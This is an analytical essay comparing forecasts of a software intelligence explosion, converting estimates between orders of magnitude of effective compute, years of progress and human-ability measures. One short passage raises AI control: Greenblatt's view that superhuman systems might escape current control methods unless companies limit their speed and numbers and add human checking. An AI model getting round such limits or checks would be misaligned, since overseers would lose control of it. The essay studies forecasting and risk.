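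The highest estimate is based on the relationship between human brain size and IQ. People whose brains are one SD larger than average (about 12% by volume) score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size equals about 20 successive increases of 12%, so it would add about six SDs of IQ if the relationship held that far. But when developers scale up an AI efficiently, they split the extra compute between a larger model and more training data. Ten times the compute makes the model about three times as large, which halves the estimate to three SDs.

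This extrapolation goes far beyond the size of any human brain. The correlation may also reflect things other than size, such as ageing, which shrinks the brain and lowers test scores. But the comparison could also understate the gains from making an AI larger, because a larger AI usually gets more data, whereas a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from. Greenblatt puts limited weight on the comparison, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

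| Evidence | SDs per OOM | SDs gained from six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.7–1 | 4–6 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | About 1 | About 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 12–24 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 12–36 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 1.2 | 7.2 |

The language-model evidence is the most relevant, because the systems that automate AI research will probably descend from language models. It supports a slightly lower figure than Greenblatt's, and even that difference could matter in practice. He thinks companies probably couldn't control AI systems six SDs above the human range with methods like today's. At four SDs, they might just manage it with tight limits on the systems' speed and numbers and a lot of human checking.

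### Why rank and standard deviations diverge

Greenblatt's two measures of ability roughly agree for good professionals but give very different results beyond the best one. In a profession of two million people, ranks and SDs correspond as follows:

| SDs above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million |
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 63 |
| 5 | Just above the best person |
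| 6 | Best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best of 400,000 Earths |

Each additional SD above the median improves a person's rank by a larger factor than the last, because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its ends. Moving from one SD to two improves rank sixfold, while moving from six to seven improves it 800-fold. Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs correspond to about a 20-fold rise in rank for someone who starts 1.5 SDs above the median, so his two rates agree there, but to about a 1,000-fold rise for an AI that starts level with the best person.

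If E is the number of OOMs gained and a is a constant, the fraction of people still better than the AI is 10^(−aE) in the rank model and roughly 10^(−(aE)²) in the SD model. If some amount of progress leaves one person in a thousand ahead of the AI, twice as much progress leaves one in a million ahead under the rank model and one in a trillion under the SD model.

Over six OOMs, the rank and SD models give enormously different results. In research fields other than AI, the rank model puts Greenblatt's AI level with the best person from about a million Earths. The SD model puts it about 11 SDs above the median, or level with the best person from roughly 3 × 10²¹ Earths.

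Greenblatt prefers the SD model because of AI's progress in Go. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could build today would be three to eight OOMs past the point where programs first beat the best human, and he is confident that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank model, reaching that level would take about seven OOMs, and three OOMs would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths. But AI has historically taken a long time to cross the human range, so he expects the SD model to overstate progress among top humans, where the rank model may be more accurate.

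Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends at seven to nine SDs above the median, because brains have physical limits. If so, no number of imaginary Earths would contain a person at 11 SDs. He treats the SD scale as a measure of some underlying ability that can keep rising beyond the human range.

More ability may not bring proportionally better results. In AI research, the best scientists at a company achieve far more than the median ones, so returns to ability seem high throughout the human range, but they could fall sharply just above it. In a field where the best people are already close to the best possible performance, an AI six standard deviations better might achieve little more than they do.

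### Extrapolating the gap from median to best

Greenblatt also describes a method that estimates progress directly in years, without an exchange rate. A forecaster measures how long AI took to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the company's few best researchers, then assumes that ability keeps rising at the same pace.

In his example, AI takes two years at the ordinary rate of progress to cross the gap between the median employee and the best few. If the year after full automation brings five years of progress, AI advances by 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 more gaps of the same size. Each gap is about three SDs if the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the median of a field of two million and the best few are 4.5 SDs above that median. The total gain is about 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the exchange rate.

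This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Greenblatt's example already implies nearly the same rate. He chose the two-year crossing for illustration. At his baseline of 1.2 OOMs a year, two years are about 2.4 OOMs, so a three-SD gap implies 1.3 SDs per OOM.

The answer depends heavily on the crossing time. In Greenblatt's other example, AI's earlier help makes the crossing count as three years, and the same forecast then gives only 1.7 gaps, or about five SDs.

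The method works with any measure that rises smoothly through the human range and might continue beyond it, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher gets from a given amount of compute. It fails if AI improves in ways very unlike the ways people differ from each other. Nobody can apply it properly until AI has passed through the whole human range.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses the same gap to define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the top human researcher at an AI company as that person is above the median one. If crossing the gap from median to top takes two years of AI progress, getting from the top human to superintelligence takes four, so the five years Greenblatt forecasts would be enough. If crossing it takes three years of progress, superintelligence takes six, and five would fall short.

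The model also estimates the effect of a gap in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. Each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by a constant factor, though this growth slows as taste nears its limits. A survey of 12 people supported this pattern within the human range, but there is no comparable evidence above that range.

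If each gap continued to multiply the value of an experiment by about four, an AI's experiments would be about 32 times as valuable as the best human's after 2.5 gaps, and about ten times as valuable after 1.7. A modest disagreement about the crossing time therefore leads to a threefold difference in estimated research output.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Greenblatt's evidence ends with o3, and newer results test his rates only indirectly. The closest of these are about research taste. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

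The results led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. They also influenced Halstead's estimate of 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his at 3, which was already higher. Lifland also raised his estimate of the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7-fold to fourfold. The evidence suggests somewhat larger gains per OOM than the forecasters had expected, but their estimates still differ by more than the results changed any of them.

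Models look less capable in tests of ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) described a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index.

The two results give different starting times for the median-to-best method. The P-Zero tasks suggest that AI has already reached expert level in one part of research, while Epoch AI's tasks suggest that it hasn't yet reached the level of an ordinary employee, at least at that organisation. A forecaster who measured only taste would therefore time a different move from median to best than one who measured whole jobs, and would extrapolate a different rate.

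Epoch AI's index measures capability without comparing AI to people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which developed the method behind it, found that capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the scale uses no information about dates or compute. This gives some support for treating each year of progress as an equal step, although progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the leading score at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. Fifteen points is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

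The points have no human equivalent, but they can be roughly compared with revenue. The annual revenue of the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. Some of that growth has other causes, such as companies devoting more of their computers to serving customers, so revenue growth doesn't measure how much more capable the models became.

Recent evidence also makes the correction for earlier acceleration more important. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to and guesses that AI causes around 80% of the speedup. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

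If the crossing from median to best took two calendar years at that pace, it would count as 3.4 years of unassisted progress. Five years of progress would then cover about 1.5 gaps instead of 2.5. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI causes the same share of the acceleration across that range, five years of progress would cover between one and two gaps. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to match the best human researchers during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. If they are right, forecasters will soon be able to replace the assumed crossing time with a measured one.

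## What does the unit leave out?

A typical past year of AI progress brought larger computers and better algorithms, made existing abilities cheaper, and gave people twelve months to get used to the results. A software intelligence explosion would change that mix, so a forecast of three years of progress in one year could come true for some of these things but not others.

### When an order of magnitude changes in value

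Forethought assumes that doubling effective compute after full automation will improve AI as much as a doubling has in recent years, but mentions two ways this could be wrong. A company might have to spend much of its compute on generating high-quality training data, which developers didn't need to do in the past, so each doubling would improve AI less. Researchers might also find architectures or algorithms that gain more from scale than today's do.

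The compute needed to generate data matters most if it keeps growing. If a company starts using half its compute to generate data and stays at half, it loses a factor of two once. That is 0.3 OOMs, or less than a third of a year of progress at tenfold growth per year. But if every tenfold improvement in algorithms needs so much extra data that only a fivefold gain remains, each OOM counts as only 0.7 OOMs, and ten years of progress become seven.

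One answer, which Forethought suggests in a footnote, is to treat generating artificial data as one more technique for raising effective compute. If that data takes a lot of compute to generate, software supplies fewer OOMs, but each OOM still represents the same amount of progress. This makes the unit more consistent, but it moves the problem to estimating how many OOMs software can supply. Forethought based its estimates of past software progress on years when developers used little compute to generate data.

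Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a more basic difficulty. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they are. Chess players, for example, are usually rated in Elo, which is the logarithm of a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, so their strength has grown exponentially.

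Counting in years avoids the choice of scale for past progress, because GPT-3.5 came three years after GPT-2 on any scale. But an AI better than any that exists has no release date yet, so a forecaster has to extend a trend, and a trend that looks steady on one scale may be speeding up or slowing down on another.

### A new paradigm

Forethought argues that thirty years of progress in one year would take either 30 OOMs of efficiency gains or a radically new approach to AI that brought huge progress without much growth in effective compute. A reader asked Davidson how the second could happen, since the old methods would need more compute to match any leap in capability, which makes it a leap in effective compute by definition. The reader suggested that the growth in effective compute might be infinite if no amount of compute would be enough for the old methods.

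Davidson answered that the gain could be huge by the old paradigm's measure and small by the new one's. Suppose that in the new paradigm each doubling of compute improves AI as much as a thousandfold increase does today. An improvement in algorithms of two OOMs, measured in the new paradigm, is between six and seven doublings. Each doubling is worth three of today's OOMs, so the improvement is about 20 OOMs by the old measure. At tenfold growth a year, that is two years of progress by the new measure and about 20 years by the old one.

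A definition of effective compute with a fixed reference date gives twenty, which is closer to what most people would mean by the phrase. But it requires an estimate of what today's methods would achieve with 10²⁰ times as much compute, and no experiment can check that estimate. If today's methods could never reach the new level, the count is infinite and doesn't show how capable the AI is, so a forecaster would do better to describe what the AI can do.

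The Forethought simulation leaves out new paradigms and the chance that the current approach stops producing gains soon after full automation. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect it to understate the probability of both very large and very small explosions.

### What hardware buys that software doesn't

Ten times as many chips and algorithms ten times as efficient let a company train equally capable models, because that is how effective compute is defined. They differ in what else the company gets:

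| | Ten times the hardware | Ten times the training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Best model the company can train | Equally capable | Equally capable |
| Copies of a model at today's level | 10 times as many | 3 to 10 times as many |
| Raw computation for experiments | 10 times as much | No change |

The range for copies comes from how developers balance model size against training data. An improvement that cuts training compute tenfold may make a model only about three times smaller, so that it takes about a third as much compute to run, because the rest of the reduction comes from needing less data. Some other improvements cut the compute for running a model by as much as the compute for training it.

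The unit also leaves out experiments, which may matter more than the copies it leaves out. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute accounts for two-thirds of the input to research and labour for one-third. Allowing for this cuts the returns to research effort to about a third, which puts them below 1, so progress would slow down. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calls this kind of objection one of the strongest, but concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of compute won't slow an explosion until its late stages.

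A company can also use software gains to run more copies of a model, run them faster or make them better, so Greenblatt had to assume a mix. Forethought converts all of these gains into copies. It counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the number of copies. Half a doubling comes from models needing less compute to run, and the other one and a half represent the value of a more capable model.

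### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects to models that treat quantity and quality as interchangeable. If enough copies could always make up for lower ability, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, and a shortage of work on one task holds back the research overall. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Better work on a task that AI already does counts as efficiency, even though most people would call it an improvement in capability.

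With compute and human staff fixed, an explosion requires improvements in both AI efficiency and AI capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computers over more and more tasks, and its total supply of research labour doesn't grow.

At Tadepalli's central estimates, a year of software progress makes AI about 2.5 times as efficient. It also lets AI take over a little more than two-thirds of the research work that only people could do before. The effect of three such years shows why one number can't stand for both. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and supplies four times as much labour as the human researchers. The model's formula then gives the following results:

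| What improves by three years' worth | Growth in research capacity |
|---|---|
| Efficiency only | About 1.5-fold |
| Capability only | About 1.5-fold |
| Both | About 19-fold |

A forecast of "three years of software progress" fits all three rows in some sense, but only the last would feel like an explosion.

Tadepalli tests whether recent progress has been fast enough for an explosion by comparing each kind of improvement with the growth in research staff. The ratio is 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires, and 3.45 for capability. Tadepalli bases the capability figure on METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

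All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of the draws and capability in 85%, but both did so in only 49%. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion. One of the four sources for efficiency implies growth of about 3.2-fold a year and another only 1.1-fold. An explosion happened in 85% of the draws in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

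The result applies more to the years before full automation than to the years Forethought counts, because Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people. Once AI can do every task, capability in this sense cannot increase, and any further improvement is efficiency. A single number is then easier to defend, though it still combines doing tasks better with doing them with fewer resources.

The model also leaves out the compute that experiments use. In the model, an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as more efficient, although other forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of an explosion. Similarly, Ord says that models that track only efficiency describe what he calls a labour explosion, with more and more workers of the same quality. He treats these models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

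### Uneven ability

An AI that fully automates AI research won't have the same strengths and weaknesses as the people it replaces. Forethought therefore defines its starting point only by the AI's effect on progress, which must be as large as if 30 fast copies had replaced each researcher. This is enough to start the simulation, but it doesn't specify which parts of research the AI does well or what it can do outside research.

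Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They say most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind, where progress has been rapid. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

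In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that current benchmarks concentrate on abilities AI has already mastered and mostly miss others, including lifelong learning, memory for particular events, social reasoning and the ability to judge one's own thinking. A measure of progress built from today's benchmarks would barely reflect a lack of progress in these skills.

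The gap between progress in programming and mathematics and progress in open-ended work could remain even after a very large explosion. Ord thinks performance might level off, even with unlimited effective compute, on tasks where nobody has a clean way to score an AI's output. If an explosion brought five years of progress in programming and mathematics but only one year in open-ended work, the average of three years would understate the first and overstate the second.

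Time horizons can mislead in the same way. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the average time between errors grows tenfold at each step, which looks like steady exponential progress. Measured by success rate, the same improvement goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and progress appears to be running out. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

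Defenders of the unit can point out that AI progress has always been uneven. GPT-3.5 and o3 were much better at some things than others, so an ordinary year of progress already includes some imbalance. The count becomes misleading only if the imbalance grows, and Kapoor and colleagues think it is growing. Automated researchers could also work on whatever AI does worst. The research trial was a first round, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with better models.

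AI can't fully automate AI research while it fails at the open-ended parts of the work. Continued failure at those parts would delay the start of the explosion that Forethought describes, but wouldn't necessarily make it smaller. AI could remain weak throughout the explosion at skills that AI research doesn't need.

### Years counted in costs

Another way to define a year of progress is by how far the price of AI falls. Roodman (2026) measured this for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

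Roodman's rate, a roughly 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score, is close to the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Forethought uses, but the two measure different things. Cheaper chips, price cuts and distillation all lower the cost of a score without improving the best model. Three years at Roodman's rate would make existing abilities about 2,200 times cheaper, but AI might still be unable to do anything new.

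Even among cost-based measures, the length of a "year" depends on which abilities are included. According to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Epoch AI study, the price of reaching a given score falls fastest when that score was recently a record. It falls by 66% a quarter at first, or about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows after two years.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example of the difference. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at about 1/725 of the cost. That drop in cost equals 2.6 years of progress at the average rate of 13-fold a year, but 1.5 years at the rate for recent records, which is about how long it took.

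The next table puts three years of progress on different yardsticks, using METR's growth rate since 2023 for time horizons:

| Yardstick | Change in an ordinary year | Change in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, Forethought's baseline | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| Cost of a given score | 13 times cheaper | 2,200 times cheaper |
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | 6.9 times as long | 330 times as long |

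In an ordinary period, the choice between these measures hardly matters, because three calendar years bring roughly three years of progress on all of them. During an explosion, they could advance at different rates. If a company used all its software gains to train smarter models, the frontier could move ahead by years while the cost of running the best model stayed the same. If it used them to serve customers cheaply, the opposite could happen. A forecast in years is therefore incomplete without the measure it uses.

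### What calendar time supplies

The unit doesn't measure how much time people get to adapt to AI progress. In a past year of progress, people used the new models and found their faults, companies changed how they worked, and governments had some time to respond. If three years of progress happened in one year, they would have four months to adapt to each year's worth.

Ord expects a faster pace to favour work that creates risks over work that reduces them, such as safety research, careful discussion inside the company and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Bigger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. If a company releases a model every six months, progress at ten times the usual pace would put each release five years ahead of the last instead of half a year, a larger step than the one from GPT-3.5 to o3.

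Small gaps between companies would grow too. A rival three months behind is normally a quarter of a year of progress behind, but at ten times the pace it would be two and a half years of progress behind. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one company ends up far ahead of everyone else.

Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, and they think this will determine how quickly AI affects society. In medicine, for example, AI might quickly find many promising drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, however, and want researchers to ask how regulators could speed up drug testing, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. This is a fair answer to part of the objection, because institutions could also speed up, and better AI might help them. But someone would have to begin the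 reforms before the explosion began.

Calendar time may also limit the progress itself. Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to the program around a model, to months for better pre-training, to decades for a new way of making chips. He thinks companies could greatly shorten many of these times but probably couldn't bring them close to zero. If a company needed at least a month to train and test each new model, it could produce at most twelve models a year. Making three years of progress in one year would then require a modest three months' worth of progress per model, while making ten years of progress would require ten months' worth.

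User feedback is hard to speed up for the same reason. Copies of an AI can test a new model around the clock, but they may not find the faults that millions of people would find by using it for a year.

The Forethought forecast leaves out pauses, which would reduce the average speed of a fast explosion more than that of a slow one. Suppose a company took a month to check its systems after each year's worth of progress. An explosion that would have brought three years of progress in twelve months would take fifteen, so its average speed would fall from 3 times normal to 2.4. One that would have brought ten years of progress in twelve months would take twenty-two, a fall from 10 times normal to about 5.5.

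## How do published forecasts compare on one scale?

Forecasters state the size of a software intelligence explosion in different units, which makes their forecasts look further apart than they are. Most published figures lie between two and ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. The main exception is from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote for Epoch AI in 2025 that they doubted an explosion would make software even ten times (one OOM) as efficient.

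The table also includes Davidson's earlier model from 2023, as Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise it, and a threshold Greenblatt once set for a "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion. Bold figures are the forecasters' own, italic figures are Davidson's conversion of *AI 2027*, and the rest come from arithmetic.

| Forecast | As stated | OOMs | Years at 10× a year | Years at 35× a year |
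|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | Less than a tenfold gain in efficiency | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 0.7 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2–3 OOMs, if an explosion happens (65% likely) | **2–3** | 2–3 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Greenblatt's earlier bar | Over 500-fold, "roughly >5 years of algorithmic progress" | Over 2.7 | Over 2.7 | Over 1.7 |
| Forethought, about 60% likely | At least three years in one year | **3** | **3** | 1.9 |
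| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100,000-fold gain from software | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Aschenbrenner | Five or more OOMs in a year or less | **5 or more** | 5 or more | 3.2 or more |
| Greenblatt's median | Six OOMs, or about five years, in the first year | **6** | 6 | 3.9 |
| *AI 2027*, to a superintelligent AI researcher | Eight months | *6* | *6* | 3.9 |
| *AI 2027*, to general superintelligence | Thirteen months | *10* | *10* | 6.5 |
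| Forethought, about 20% likely | At least ten years in one year | **10** | **10** | 6.5 |

Greenblatt's two forecasts both refer to five years of progress, but the amounts of progress are very different. His earlier forecast used a bar of five years of algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, which is 500-fold growth. His forecast for Redwood Research has a median of five years of all AI progress at 15-fold a year, which is nearly million-fold growth. Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress is twice as many years as that median but about one order of magnitude less growth.

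Some rows give the progress expected within a year, while those for Erdil and Barnett, Davidson's 2023 model and Greenblatt's earlier threshold concern total progress, however long it takes. Some forecasts are medians, and others give the probability of reaching a threshold. The fairest comparison between Greenblatt and Forethought therefore uses his median of six OOMs and the Forethought run with every input at its middle value, which produces slightly more than four years of progress in the first year.

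The last column probably understates Greenblatt's forecast, because his six OOMs rest partly on an estimated speed-up and would rise with a faster baseline.

### Davidson's conversion of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not work mainly in OOMs or years of AI progress when they wrote the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*. Davidson converted their forecast so that he could compare it with his own. He needed a guess at every step:

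1. *AI 2027* starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the job of the best human programmers faster and cheaply. Davidson treats it as roughly equal to ASARA, because it is better at coding and perhaps a little worse at having ideas.
2. He guesses that the median researcher at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world. The best researcher is then 1,000 times higher in rank.
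3. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice that gap. Davidson counts this as two 1,000-fold improvements, or a million-fold rise in rank.
4. He guesses that ASARA starts at about 100th place, which adds another factor of 100.
5. At Greenblatt's rate of a 20-fold rise in rank per OOM, the total rise of 100 million takes about six OOMs.
6. At tenfold growth a year, six OOMs are six years of AI progress.

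The median *AI 2027* forecast is that this takes eight months, which means six years of progress in eight months. The forecast then puts superintelligence in every cognitive field five months later. Davidson assumes that this second step requires another four years of progress, for a total of ten years of progress in thirteen months. His own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that.

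Changing one guess at a time moves the six years as follows:

| Guess | Davidson's value | Alternative | Years of progress in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| World rank of the median researcher | 1,000th | 10,000th | 7.7 |
| World rank of ASARA | 100th | 10th | 5.4 |
| Rise in rank per OOM | 20-fold | 10-fold | 8.0 |
| Measure of ability | Rank | Standard deviations | 3.5 |

The last row uses Greenblatt's other exchange rate, 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM. In a field of two million people, the best researcher is 1.6 SDs above the 1,000th best and 1 SD above the 100th. Adding the first gap of 1 SD to two gaps of 1.6 SDs gives 4.2 SDs, or 3.5 OOMs.

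SDs seem a good choice here because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers' work follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so twice the gap on that scale means twice as many SDs. But Greenblatt's own illustration puts the gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers at 3 SDs. With that wider gap, the answer returns to nearly six years.

The result also depends on the starting point. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all of AI research only when it reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher, about four months after the superhuman coder. Counting from then removes the factor of 100 and leaves 4.6 years of progress in four months. That is less progress, but the pace is about fourteen times normal instead of nine.

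Davidson's estimate of four years for the final stretch has the least support. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged this stretch to be about one and a half times as long as the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. Applied to Davidson's figures, that ratio would make the stretch seven years of progress instead of four. The whole forecast would then be thirteen years of progress in thirteen months.

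### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

The original *AI 2027* forecast measures the distance to the next milestone in human-only time, the years a fixed team on fixed hardware would need to reach it. It then converts this to calendar time using an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how much AI speeds up software research.

| Step | Human-only time, median | 80% interval | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar time, median |
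|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 1.5–10 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3–380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| To general superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4–1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The four-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time.

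To get the 19 years, suppose people have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI matches a median researcher at the company, and need to do five more before it matches the best. The total has then grown 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. A superintelligent researcher is two more gaps of that size away, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 to almost 34, which takes another 19 years. If the first gap had taken ten years instead of five, the total would have to double each time, and the answer would be 60 years.

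The 95-year figure is the least reliable. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the argument for it as too confusing to interpret, and the interval runs from 2.4 to a million years, so the estimate barely constrains that step.

Human-only years measure research effort, while years of AI progress measure the resulting improvement. Getting from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent researcher takes 4 + 19 = 23 human-only years. Davidson converts the same gap to six years of AI progress, or twelve years of software progress if software supplies half of all AI progress. The human-only figure is larger partly because the hypothetical human team never grows.

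A progress multiplier of 25 means that software research is moving 25 times as fast at one moment, not that AI will make 25 years of progress in a year. If software accounts for half of AI progress, AI as a whole would advance 12.5 times as fast at that moment. The pace would then change as discoveries got harder and AI got better.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher is much higher than Forethought's middle value of eight for the initial speed-up, mostly because the forecasts use different definitions. Both start from a tenfold speed-up of software research, taken from the same survey of five researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply by 2.5, because their AI matches the company's best researcher instead of its average one. Forethought lowers the figure to eight, partly to allow for easy improvements already used up, an adjustment Kokotajlo and Lifland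 leave out of their multiplier.

### The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this method with its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which directly uses effective compute, defined as software efficiency multiplied by training compute. In the model, research labour and experiments improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and research taste, which speeds up further research. Hardware keeps growing in this model, whereas Forethought holds it fixed.

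The forecasters also have to estimate how much effective compute would automate all coding at an AI company. They first did this by extending METR's time horizons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

In this model, effective compute grows 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 45-fold a year. That is faster than any of the baselines compared earlier, including Anthropic's, so a year of progress is larger in this model. Its published forecasts are not in the first table because they are dates and calendar times between milestones.

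The new model's original forecasts were more cautious than *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, at Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

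Growing compute and better coding can still produce a fast takeoff. In the model, the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence is 26% within one year and 43% within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and manufacturing, and because companies could switch to research that needs less compute.

Early results also pointed to a slower takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places within 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

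In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved sharply in the other direction. They inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, an outcome they had given less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. That speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The two comparisons with the scenario can both be right, because the earlier one covers a range of measurable predictions, while this one covers only how much AI speeds up research.

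Their new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combines several extrapolations:

| What the forecasters extrapolate | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| AI's boost to software research per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
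| The AI Futures model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods extrapolate simple trends, and only the last one models further acceleration from automation. The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar date by a simpler method. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Like the AI Futures forecasts, this predicts when AI will reach a level of ability. Converting it to years of progress would also require a guess about how much progress is needed to reach that level.

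### Disagreements that survive conversion

Erdil and Barnett still disagree with the other forecasters when all the forecasts are given in orders of magnitude (OOMs). According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Erdil and Barnett argue that the returns to software research (r) are probably near or below 1 after allowing for the need for data and experiments. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 soon, and software to improve less than tenfold.

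Erdil and Barnett also expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work. Research and development explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, and most of the rest comes from giving workers more capital. They add that AI research requires so many different abilities that AI might automate much other work first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research could quickly produce large new capabilities even if most of the economic value eventually comes from elsewhere. They expect companies to automate AI research early because it mostly requires thinking, and companies have the data and a strong incentive. The source of economic value is weak evidence about how far software can improve, so the dispute is mainly about r.

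Part of the gap may arise because forecasters stop counting at different points. In Forethought's middle run, progress accelerates for only about the first two OOMs, then slows but stays well above its normal pace for a while. If Erdil and Barnett mean only the accelerating stage, they are closer to Forethought than the table suggests. They are much further from Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose *AI 2027* forecast implies an r of about 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2.

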